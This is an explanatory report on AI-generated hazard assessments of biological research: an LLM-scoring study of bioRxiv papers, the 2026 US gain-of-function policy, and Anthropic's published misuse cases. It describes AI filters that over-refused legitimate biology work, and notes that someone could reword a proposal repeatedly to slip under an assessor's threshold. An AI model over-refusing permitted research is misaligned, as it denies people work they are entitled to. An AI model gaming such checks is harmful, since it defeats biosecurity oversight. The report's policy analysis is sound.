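# Who Controls and Sees AI-Generated Assessments of Research Hazards

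## What an AI hazard assessment contains and who might hold it

A hazard assessment is a judgment of how much harm a research project, or a whole direction of research, could cause. It normally consists of a score, the reasons for it and some statement of confidence. Scientists and officials have made such judgments in committee for decades, mostly about biology. The *Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) traces the US practice back nearly fifty years, to the agency's first guidelines for experiments with spliced DNA.

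Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can do a version of this work. Someone gives the model a proposal and a scoring guide, and it returns a score with a short explanation. A model can go through everything a funder receives, while a committee has time only for the few projects that someone already finds worrying. This creates a new kind of record, a file on how a researcher's work might hurt people, which can exist before the work begins. Institutions have barely begun to settle who should run these systems, who should see the files, and what a researcher can do about a bad one.

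The assessor is the AI system together with the people who write its instructions and set the thresholds for how much danger is acceptable. A holder is any person or body that has an assessment and can decide who else sees it. A flag is the decision to treat a project as potentially dangerous, usually because its score has passed a threshold.

Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use research, meaning research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of gene therapy, which rests on knowledge that could also help someone engineer a pathogen. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, gives another example in its announcement *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Scientists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure,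 by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Much of medicine is dual-use in this sense, so the label alone is a poor reason to stop research.

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may do harm or enable someone to do it. Issuing a correction can undo some of the damage from a false claim, but it is no remedy when the information is true. A hazard assessment can itself be an information hazard. If it explains well why a project is dangerous, a malicious reader can learn from it which project to copy and what to use it for.

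### From a text to a flag

An assessor can judge a proposal, a manuscript or a whole field's literature, and each requires a different judgment. A proposal has no results yet, so the assessment is a forecast. For a manuscript, the assessor mostly has to judge what would happen if the results spread. A review of a field's literature could in principle reveal a danger that no single paper contains, when one group has published a method and another has published the thing to apply it to.

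The closest real example of AI hazard assessment is a research study that rated papers already public, using a system that no funder runs. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post manuscripts before peer review. They searched these for dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361, and took the 1,000 most recent. They then gave each title and abstract to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and told it to act as a biosecurity expert and score the text from 0 to 5 on seventeen criteria. Nine criteria followed existing categories of worrying dual-use research, such as changes to the range of species a pathogen can infect, and three covered potential pandemic pathogens. The team devised the other five to catch technical detail that could make misuse easier.

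A score of 0 meant no evidence, 3 meant clear indirect evidence or partial direct evidence, and 5 meant an explicit statement in the abstract. For every score above 0, the model had to give a line or two of evidence and note whether the abstract reported the concern or only implied it. The team ran each assessment three times, shuffling the order of the criteria, and averaged the scores. The team flagged a paper if its average on any criterion reached 3.

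GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, but a flag doesn't establish that a paper is dangerous. The team also ran the system on a recent paper about how a bat coronavirus might spill over into other species, a standard public health question, and the model flagged it on three criteria. Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale check by human experts, so nobody can tell from their data what share of harmless papers the model flagged. As a control, they ran the model on 500 random biology papers that the word search had passed over. These averaged 0.02, against 1.16 for the 1,000 it had picked. This shows that the model can tell pathogen research from other biology, which the word search could already more or less do. The control doesn't test the main question, which is whether the model can tell dangerous pathogen research from the harmless kind.

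Scores also depended heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.16 on the screened papers, while gpt-oss:120b averaged 0.19. At the same threshold of 3, gpt-oss:120b would presumably have flagged far fewer papers.

GPT-4.1's ratings were also not very consistent across the three runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. None of the seventeen criteria reached 0.80, the usual threshold for reliable conclusions. Eight reached 0.67, the minimum for tentative findings. The two lowest values were for routes to making or acquiring a dangerous agent (0.33) and for details relevant to weapons (0.40). Those are judgments about information hazards in the strict sense, so the ratings were least consistent where a mistake about disclosure would probably do the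 most harm. GPT-4.1 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well be more consistent, though consistent ratings can still be wrong.

### An invented proposal, and five things to share or withhold

Suppose a microbiologist asks a public funder for money to make yogurt bacteria survive drying and heat, so that dairies in hot countries can store starter cultures without a refrigerator. The funder's AI assessor scores the proposal 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the proposal gets a flag because the threshold is 0.7. The assessor's written explanation is that methods for keeping live bacteria stable might also work on harmful species, and its stated confidence is moderate. The project is in fact harmless, since people already eat these bacteria in yogurt.

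The 0.81 is a position on a scale that the assessor's operators defined, not an 81% chance of disaster. It could be read as a probability only if somebody had checked past scores against what later happened, which is very hard for rare catastrophes.

The funder now has five different things, and can share or withhold each of them separately:

1. The flag, a plain yes or no.
2. The score. Next to the threshold it shows how close the call was, and anyone who holds many scores can rank proposals by danger, which flags alone don't allow.
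3. The written reasons. The microbiologist needs these in order to answer the charge or change the experiment. For a project that really is dangerous, they are also the part that would help an attacker most.
4. The ability to query the assessor. The microbiologist could drop the heat treatment, resubmit and see whether the score falls below 0.7. Somebody hiding a dangerous project could reword it in the same way until it passed.
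5. Statistics over many assessments, such as how many proposals the assessor flags, in which fields, and how often wrongly.

Nobody can interpret the 0.81 without the last of these. If the funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which five are truly dangerous, and the assessor catches all five but wrongly flags 5% of the other 995, there will be about 50 false flags and five correct ones. A flagged proposal then has roughly a one in eleven chance of being dangerous, but a security officer who sees only the flag could easily take it for near proof.

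In practice, different people already see different parts of an assessment. When Anthropic's automated filter blocks a biology question, users see that a weaker model has taken over, so in effect they see the flag. In August 2026, Anthropic gave the public a statistic, announcing that a revision had cut these biology switches by about 85% in its tests. The announcement describes the filter's rules in general terms but doesn't include them. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues released their prompts, scoring guides and annotated dataset, so anyone with access to the same model can run a copy of their assessor.

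The separation is imperfect in practice. If the funder keeps the flag secret but suddenly asks the microbiologist for a biosafety plan, the microbiologist can guess that there was a flag. A person with unlimited queries can work out roughly where the threshold lies, and many of the reasons, by changing one sentence at a time.

### Who would want to know what

The possible holders of the yogurt assessment include the microbiologist, their university, the funder, and the company whose model did the scoring, if it keeps a record of the exchange. A journal might make or receive one later, when the manuscript arrives. A security agency could ask for a copy, and so could a foreign government with which that agency shares information. After a leak or a publication the holders include rival laboratories and everybody else. Five of these parties show how far apart the interests lie:

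- The author wants the reasons first, and then a chance to resubmit. The false flag rate would help too, as an argument that 0.81 is weak evidence. They would also like to know who else has seen the flag, because a reputation for dangerous work could follow them to the next funder.
- The funder has to pay, refuse, ask for changes or call in human experts, and for that it needs the score and the reasons. It should also want to know how many dangerous proposals the assessor misses, which its own list of flags can't reveal.
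- A security agency probably cares little about yogurt. It would look at the technique, the people, and any similar proposals elsewhere. It may want the scores below 0.7 as well, since that threshold reflects how much risk the funder tolerates and the agency may tolerate less.
- A rival laboratory gains from the bare flag, if the flag could cost a competitor the grant. The written reasons would be worth more still, because they describe an unpublished idea.
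- The public has a claim to know whether the system works and how many flagged projects get money anyway. Statistics answer most of that. People who live next to the laboratory can reasonably ask for more.

For the yogurt proposal, full disclosure would cause the author some embarrassment and perhaps the loss of a head start, but for a proposal that really is dangerous, it could help someone carry out an attack. The holder has to decide how much to disclose before knowing for certain which kind of proposal it has.

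### What exists in late 2026

No funder or government appears to use AI to forecast how dangerous a research project could become. This is only weakly established, because an agency that did so for security reasons would have little reason to announce it. Several related practices do exist, and each includes some elements of such forecasting.

AI companies run hazard classifiers inside their products, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the main model answers. They judge the hazard of a single request, not of a research program. Anthropic trains its classifier on examples that staff derive from written rules. When the classifier flags a question to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the question to a model with weaker biological skills. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that the filter would affect many legitimate users, and then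 rewrote the rules to let more benign questions through. The 85% drop in its tests came from people changing the rules, and a funder's threshold of 0.7 would also be a human choice. OpenAI has similar filters, which it switched off so that outside testers could probe a new model's abilities, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It also offers a less restricted service to vetted institutions, and acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. Companies that watch for misuse can come to hold something closer to a file on a research effort, as with the five possible weapons-related cases at Anthropic that Bettelheim and Owens describe in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026).

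Funders use AI to sort applications, but for merit or security checks on people rather than for research hazards. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona piloted AI sorting of biomedical proposals (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, 2024) and then decided to adopt it systematically. In Britain, an AI system removed half the applications in one publicly funded cybersecurity call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). In a trial described in Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, a system ranked a university funder's whole pool of applications and wrote detailed reports in two days for roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

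The security checks concern who the applicants are. The US Transportation Department uses AI to trace grant applicants' links to foreign adversaries, as Graham reports in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (2026). *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a similar plan for academics with defense funding. It also reports experts' warnings that a system that misclassifies research partnerships could hide real espionage unless people make the final judgment.

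People still judge how dangerous a line of research might be. Universities have institutional biosafety committees, whose role NIH proposed to strengthen in August 2026, and the United States Government (2026) policy on high-risk life sciences research also relies on human reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving some of this work to AI. An independent AI overseer would check each genetic sequence that an AI agent orders from an automated laboratory, halt the risky orders and call in people, while another system would do ethics checks on routine, low-risk studies. These proposals concern single orders and protocols more than the long-run direction of a field.

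A funder that already uses a language model to sort every grant application could also score hazards with little technical change. It would need a different prompt, and Sharma and colleagues have published one. It would still lack a set of proposals that experts had judged independently, which it would need to measure how often the model's flags are right.

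## How funders and governments pass hazard assessments along

The United States Government policy on high-risk life sciences research, dated July 20, 2026, sets out an unusually detailed route for a hazard assessment, from the researcher to the White House. People write and pass on each assessment, so the policy is evidence about human-run review. An AI score would probably travel through the same channels if a US funder began to use one.

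The policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. This is work that could seriously harm society and that changes a biological agent in one of seven ways:

- making it more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making its hosts more susceptible
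- bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent

A wider category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that could have one of these results. Agencies may fund such a project only after a federal review finds that it doesn't fall under the ban.

### From the laboratory to the White House

Suppose the microbiologist with the heat-resistant yogurt bacteria applies to a US agency. The ban shouldn't apply. Making an agent more stable is on the list of seven, but under this policy a biological agent has to be capable of causing harm, and a sturdier yogurt culture would hardly endanger society. Before submitting the proposal, the microbiologist must state in writing that the ban doesn't apply. Such a statement is called an attestation, and a "no" is a negative attestation. At this point only the microbiologist and their university hold the assessment, which may consist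 of little more than that "no".

A microbiologist who thinks the answer may be "yes" has to go to the university's review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. The microbiologist and the committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the proposal goes in. A designated university official must also sign every application, including those that answer "no", to certify under penalty of law that it is accurate.

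The funding agency then checks the attestations on all the proposals it is considering and looks for dangerous projects that the applicants failed to declare. This is the first point at which someone outside the university can flag a project whose applicants answered "no". An agency that flags the yogurt project must notify the university and the federal review body, and ask for a full risk-benefit assessment with a plan for changing the experiments to avoid anything banned. The file is now much more sensitive because it describes in detail what could go wrong. The application also names the key people.

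Agencies must send attestations to the review body and to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. It is unclear how many they must send, because the policy refers to "all negative and positive PI attestations on all potential DGOF research" under consideration, where PI means the lead researcher and DGOF is the banned category. That could mean every negative attestation, or only those the agency doubts. The wider reading fits better with the review body's power to audit negative attestations.

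A single review body, officially called the independent third-party review body, serves the whole government. It receives the full file and should send the agency a recommendation within 90 days, "to the extent practicable". Expedited reviews, for declared emergencies and projects critical to national security, should take no more than 30 days. The agency makes the funding decision, but it presumably has little room to disagree if the body concludes that a project is banned research.

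The White House offices see a good deal of information but do not formally decide individual cases. Each year the agencies report on the reviewed projects to the budget office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the president's national security adviser. The budget and science offices can also audit the agencies' attestation records. They have more power over the rules, because both belong to the Executive Office of the President, which gives final clearance to every agency's plan for carrying out the policy.

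Researchers keep assessing their own work after they receive funding. If they find that a project may be banned research, they must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

A researcher or university that violates the policy can lose current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for life sciences money. This applies to a deliberately false "no", but agencies may also punish a failure to recognize and report dangerous research that nobody had anticipated. Grant terms will make compliance material to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money with false statements. A needless "yes" leads to some months of paperwork and delay. A cautious university lawyer might well tell the yogurt microbiologist to declare the project, especially as the policy has no appeal process.

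The definitions add to this pressure. A project has the potential for a dangerous result if experts would expect one with "non-trivial likelihood", and reasonable experts could disagree widely about what meets that threshold. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes a news report in which Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that implementation could range from too permissive to too restrictive. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting such work down would weaken the response to outbreaks.

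### What outsiders see, and what insiders add

The review body must publish a report on its recommendations each year. The report must leave out confidential business information, legitimate intellectual property, sensitive details about identifiable people, and anything that might compromise national security or the safety and security of research. The body could comply by publishing a careful summary of each case or only a count of approvals and refusals.

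It must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy doesn't specify that the public gets the names, although the United States Government announcement calls the body "public-facing".

Universities and companies that receive federal life sciences money must tell their main funding agency each year about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research they do with other money. The agency treats the report as proprietary business information where appropriate, and includes the information in its own annual report to the White House offices. So the White House may know about a privately funded project that people living near the laboratory have no way to find out about.

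The review body must also give intelligence, defense and law enforcement agencies and the State Department a chance to share what they know. An assessment could therefore rest partly on evidence that neither the researcher nor the university would be allowed to see. The agencies would probably have to learn what a proposal contains to comment usefully on it, and the policy does not limit what they may keep afterward.

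The review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of all negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum.

### What had appeared by December 2026

Very little of this seems to exist yet. Counting from July 20, the review body was due by October 18, and the agencies' guidance and the lists of foreign entities of concern were due by November 17. (One passage of the policy allows 120 days for the guidance, but another allows 180, which would make it due in mid-January 2027.) By early December, there was no sign that any of the three had been publicly announced.

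In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a web page that tracks new rules for the school's researchers, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. It also lists NIH guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, issued November 13, so the agency was still publishing biosecurity rules at the time. The government could have set up the review body without announcing it, but that would be odd for a public-facing body.

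The delay affects researchers whom NIH had already flagged. The projects NIH suspended in 2025 stay paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### The closed committee of 2017

The government has tried a second layer of review before. In January 2017, the White House science office asked federal departments to set up extra review for experiments that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Parker (2024) told a Senate committee in *Statement for the Record* that only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, did so. Under the framework HHS adopted in December 2017, an agency such as NIH had to refer these proposals to a department-level committee, which weighed risks against benefits before any money went out.

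The committee deliberated in private. By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to it. HHS funded three of them only after the researchers had changed them or removed parts, and did not fund the fourth. These figures come from *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Four cases in more than seven years could have several explanations. An NIH official told the public radio station WFDD (2023) that very few proposals are of this kind. Parker, a former military and civilian biodefense official, suggested that the framework's lack of detailed guidance, resources and an order to implement it might partly explain the low number. According to GAO, when an internal NIH committee finds that a proposal would need department-level review, the researcher may remove the risky part instead. Some dangerous experiments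 may have been dropped this way before anyone counted them, which would be a success for the framework. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart because nobody has published how many proposals NIH considered referring or what became of them.

According to WFDD, just before the COVID-19 pandemic officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the government needed to be more open about these reviews. The board's 2023 report concluded that it did and recommended reviewing a wider range of pathogen research. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) quoted an expert at George Mason University who wanted to go further and create an independent oversight agency. They also quoted Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, who thought the proposals were so vague that they could cover much useful work.

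A new policy in 2024 drew on the board's report. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) he was disappointed that the public still wouldn't get detailed information about risky projects. The 2026 policy has replaced the 2024 one. The annual public report and the named members would improve on the 2017 arrangement, if they materialize.

### Closed review and its critics

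There are decent reasons for closed review. The field is small, and a reviewer who calls a colleague's experiment reckless may find that colleague judging the reviewer's grant application a year later, so privacy makes it easier to be blunt. A file that explains how a project could cause a pandemic is plainly an information hazard. Proposals also contain unpublished ideas that a competitor would want.

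GAO's interviews suggest that some officials don't think these reasons justify withholding all information about risk reviews. Staff at two HHS agencies supported publishing general information, such as how many proposals they had turned down because of risk. Officials at one of them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, added that the department should consider security risks and proprietary or private information. The Food and Drug Administration said it didn't publish such information because nobody required it to.

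HHS had already compiled much of the material for other parts of the government. In December 2024 it sent the president's homeland security adviser a report on the results of its dual-use reviews and the safeguards for each project. GAO recommended that HHS publish key information of this kind where appropriate, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. As of December 2025, HHS also hadn't carried out GAO's 2023 recommendation to tell the public about the composition and expertise of its reviewers.

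Other parts of the system are already more open. The federal program that regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins publishes how many restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied each year. Since June 2025, NIH has expected universities to post the minutes of their biosafety committees, and a draft that NIH (2026) released in August would also require them to keep the members' names online. In UTHealth Houston's *IBC Minutes* (2025), for example, anyone can read how the committee voted, while the chair reminds members that the research protocols themselves are confidential.

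Confidential review can also hide careless work. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes internal emails from 2016, before the HHS framework existed. The organization reads them as showing that an NIH committee relied on assumptions and skipped deeper checks before letting a proposal for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan go ahead. It campaigns on this subject, so its reading deserves some caution. Still, privacy may have made it easier for the committee to be informal as well as candid.

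On balance, the critics seem right that statistics, outcomes and reviewers' names should be disclosed. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the unpublished ideas in any project, and for the written reasons behind the assessment of a truly dangerous one.

Publishing more wouldn't settle whether the reviewers are independent. The funding agencies set up the new "independent third-party" body, and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a stronger body by law, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. GAO says the board in the March 2025 bills would approve funding, whereas the body in the 2026 policy only makes recommendations.

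### A German contrast

Germany relies much more on local judgment. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of academic research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, issued joint recommendations on security-relevant research in 2014. Universities and institutes then set up their own ethics committees for such work. An applicant who sees a direct risk of serious misuse must discuss it in the application and normally gets an opinion from the local committee. That opinion is generally advisory. A national committee run by the foundation and the academy supports the local ones and reports publicly on their work.

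Usually only the researcher, the local committee and the funder hold the file, so fewer people can leak it or use it against somebody. But a researcher who overlooks or hides a danger may never come before a committee, and the scheme has no equivalent of the American audit of negative attestations.

### Where an AI assessor would fit

The 2026 policy mentions AI as a possible source of danger, but it neither provides for review by AI nor forbids it. An interagency group will monitor advances where AI and biology meet. The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

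The most natural place for an AI assessor is the funding agency, which has to search proposals for dangers that applicants didn't declare. An assessor could also help audit negative attestations. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 of them in a year and 20 are wrong. Auditing a random 25% means reading 2,500 files to find about five of the 20, if the auditors recognize every one. An AI assessor that caught 80% of the wrong attestations and had a false flag rate of 5% would produce about 515 flags, 16 of them correct, so reviewers would find about three times as many errors while reading about a fifth as many files.

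These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a model can perform this well on real proposals. In this example, 499 researchers with harmless projects would also come under suspicion. Choosing audits by an AI's scores would also stretch the current policy, which describes random audits.

An assessor at the agency would gain power over the review body, because that body can fully review only the cases that reach it. The HHS committee had the same limitation, since its work depended on what NIH chose to refer. If an AI score decided which proposals moved up, the people who set the threshold would settle most cases before the experts saw them. One reason to keep some audits random is that they would be among the few ways to discover what the assessor had missed.

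The Executive Office of the President would probably gain too. The budget office now receives attestations, and it doesn't have the staff to judge thousands of biology projects. If it could also obtain the proposals, an AI assessor would let it score and rank all of them without consulting a microbiologist. Because the Executive Office clears the agencies' plans, it could make the final decision on the assessor's instructions. With a standard as loose as "non-trivial likelihood", those instructions and the choice of model would each do much to determine what counts as dangerous. In the bioRxiv study, the choice of model made a large difference to the scores.

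Universities could also run an assessor to check proposals before anyone signs an attestation, which would help honest researchers catch problems early. But it would create a record. If the yogurt proposal scored 0.81 and the microbiologist still attested "no", an investigator could later present the score as proof that the microbiologist knew about the risk. Some universities would then declare every project the assessor flagged, and others would decide it was safer not to run the assessor.

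## Hazard assessments held by private companies

An AI company may learn about a project weeks before a researcher applies for funding, because scientists now use chatbots to draft applications, analyze data and write progress reports. Suppose the yogurt microbiologist pastes a draft proposal into Claude and asks for clearer English. Anthropic's classifier checks the request automatically. If it blocks the request, the company holds a flag on the project, along with the draft and the account that sent it, before the university or the funder has seen the proposal.

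Most flags probably go no further. When one does, human investigators take over. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they review the activity, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts, improve the filters, and share what they learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". By the end, the company has a file on a person and an institution as well as a verdict on one request.

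The file depends on the company keeping the text for a while. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its strongest biology models for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. A newer arrangement runs the automated monitoring on text stored in the customer's own systems.

### Five cases from 2026

The best evidence of what private companies' hazard assessments contain comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026. It describes five real cases of scientists using AI, all involving users who reached Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Software flagged some of the activity, but people made the hazard judgments. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that its platform might have helped biological weapons development.

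- One request was for help with a grant application for experiments that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful. The classifier blocked it. Anthropic worried about the aim together with the place, since the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The danger here was a possible pandemic strain, and the group probably had the virus in its laboratory. The classifiers had confined this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical.
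- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, in about an hour. The laboratory had links to a state. The project focused on weakening a virus, so the classifier let it through, but the same knowledge could help someone do the opposite.
- A researcher in a state-supported program built an atlas of venom components and a system for optimizing them. The stated goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the components could also incapacitate people.
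- Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national program, largely with medical aims, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of them vague in progress reports.

The classifier hardly interfered with the last two projects. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these projects involved experts working on new compounds.

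The company banned accounts in every case. In the chikungunya case, it also told government authorities and the other AI laboratories affected, though it doesn't say which governments. The operator of the platform that served these researchers was back within days of the ban, and the research continued.

In both toxin cases, Anthropic gives the users' location as the reason for the ban. A company that can ban scientists because of their location never has to show that their research was dangerous, which matters for anyone who wants to contest a hazard assessment.

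Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, that it did not assert they meant harm, and that identifying them could expose them to harm. This protection is probably limited, because Anthropic did name chikungunya and mention a military institute, and a specialist might guess the rest.

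Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, but most were ordinary civilian science, so the private company's investigators looked into at least 18 ordinary research efforts. That figure can't serve as a false flag rate, because Anthropic selected the activity by institution rather than by hazard score and didn't say how many of the 35 efforts it considered worrying.

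### What outside experts made of them

Experts disagreed sharply about the same five cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, read the report before its release and called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also read it early and saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors were covertly using AI to build pathogens.

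Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, thought the cases showed much less. He told the physician and journalist Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from them what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons program. The pathogens circulate and make people ill in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military involvement is also weak evidence, since the US military funds research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops.

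Koblentz accepted that hiding one's location could be a sign of a secret program, but said it could also mean that a scientist wanted the best available tool. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the help that their American and European colleagues already get.

Koblentz has the stronger argument, because Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's own. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Klein still found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning, and Anthropic said it had erred on the side of caution because the consequences of missing a real weapons effort could be so serious. That is a reasonable basis for refusing service but a poor one for publicly claiming that a weapons program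 exists.

To judge the cases, Koblentz would want the researchers' publication records, the institutions' affiliations, the funding, and other evidence about the country's weapons activity. Anthropic may have some of this evidence. Readers of its report have almost none, because Anthropic protected the scientists by leaving out details a skeptic would need. The company could let an independent expert examine the full files in confidence and publish a verdict. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but that does not mean they examined the evidence behind it.

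Anthropic got some praise from Tom Inglesby, the director of Johns Hopkins University's health security center, for finding these cases and making them public. But he thought it was bad news that companies do such work only voluntarily. In the statement that Gounder quotes, he added that no US government policy requires companies to evaluate their models for biological risks at the level of national security. Anthropic could have kept all five cases to itself, and another company with similar cases may have done so.

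### What the flagged scientists were told

Anthropic doesn't say what, if anything, it told the scientists. None of the steps on its threat intelligence page involves explaining a finding to the user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn people it suspects of a violation, and to limit or end their access. The policy says that a block by itself doesn't mean the user broke a rule, but the yogurt microbiologist still can't tell from this whether an investigator has since opened a file.

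Some of these scientists may not know that Anthropic assessed them. The orthopoxvirus application came through an intermediary's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned the account, the other customers presumably lost access too, and Anthropic may have had no way to contact any of the customers. A scientist in that position would see a service stop working but wouldn't learn that a foreign company had judged their research a possible weapons risk and might have told a government.

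A company has a decent argument for saying little about its detection methods, because an operator who returns within days would benefit from knowing how investigators found the first account. That argument doesn't obviously justify withholding the fact that the company found a hazard, particularly once it has shared the finding with others who may act on it.

### Access for vetted scientists

Anthropic concluded from the cases that a classifier can't reliably infer a user's intentions from highly technical text. The company therefore thinks the only safe way to offer the strongest biology abilities is through programs for trusted users. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) also argues for focusing on users, because screening content works poorly in biology when nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. It proposes verifying and monitoring users,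 with research institutions vouching for them, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering.

The companies have started to build programs that give approved scientists more access. Claude Fable 5 still refused professional biology requests after its filters improved in August, and Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes work with the US government on access to the stronger Mythos models. The government has power over this access. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was unavailable at one point in 2026, and the company restored it to a set of US organizations only after the government approved.

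OpenAI runs more than one program. In April 2026 it released models for life sciences research to selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company limited access to organizations that work on human health, do legitimate research and have strong security. According to OpenAI's *Request access* page for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, the preview is open only to eligible institutions, and those turned down may qualify later.

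OpenAI has a separate program for its mainline models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove who they are, whom they work for, and that the research fits their institution's mission. The institution must have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. The terms don't require OpenAI to give reasons and include no appeal process.

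Google similarly limited access to its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, when it offered it to research organizations through a Trusted Tester Program in 2025. The program seems to have been mainly an early trial of a new product, so it is a weaker parallel as a biosecurity check. If Anthropic is right that its biology cases were the first of their kind, neither Google nor OpenAI had published anything comparable by September.

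Vetting should reduce false flags. The yogurt proposal looks much less alarming when it comes from a named dairy scientist at a known university. But vetting also links each flag to an identified person instead of an anonymous account, and the company stores it with details of their employer's security arrangements and any reports the employer has made about them. A leak of that file would do far more damage than a leak of flags on anonymous accounts.

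Vetting also fails when the institution vouching for its researchers is itself the threat. Anthropic's own historical example is the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Many of them could have passed an identity check and described their work honestly.

### When the forecast hurts the holder

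In all five cases Anthropic was judging other people's research, and banning a handful of accounts does little harm to a large company. Anthropic deserves some credit for including unflattering details, such as how quickly Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application. A company faces a harder test when an assessment threatens its own plans.

*Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun its own drug discovery, including programs for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, and has worked with six organizations that develop medicines. Nothing suggests that this work is dangerous, but if an Anthropic model flagged one of the company's programs as hazardous, Anthropic would be the researcher, the assessor and perhaps the only holder of the assessment. Anthropic also has an interest in how the rest of the field fares, which matters if companies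 ever use hazard claims against competitors.

No AI company is known to have faced this choice over a research program, so the best evidence comes from human forecasts in an older industry. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected all the known projections of global warming that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, recorded in internal documents or scientific papers between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed.

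They compared the projections with observations in two ways. The first test compared projected and observed warming over time. The second compared how much warming each projection implied for a given change in the factors that heat the planet, because forecasters can get the climate right and still miss by misjudging future emissions. Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched independent academic and government projections of the time.

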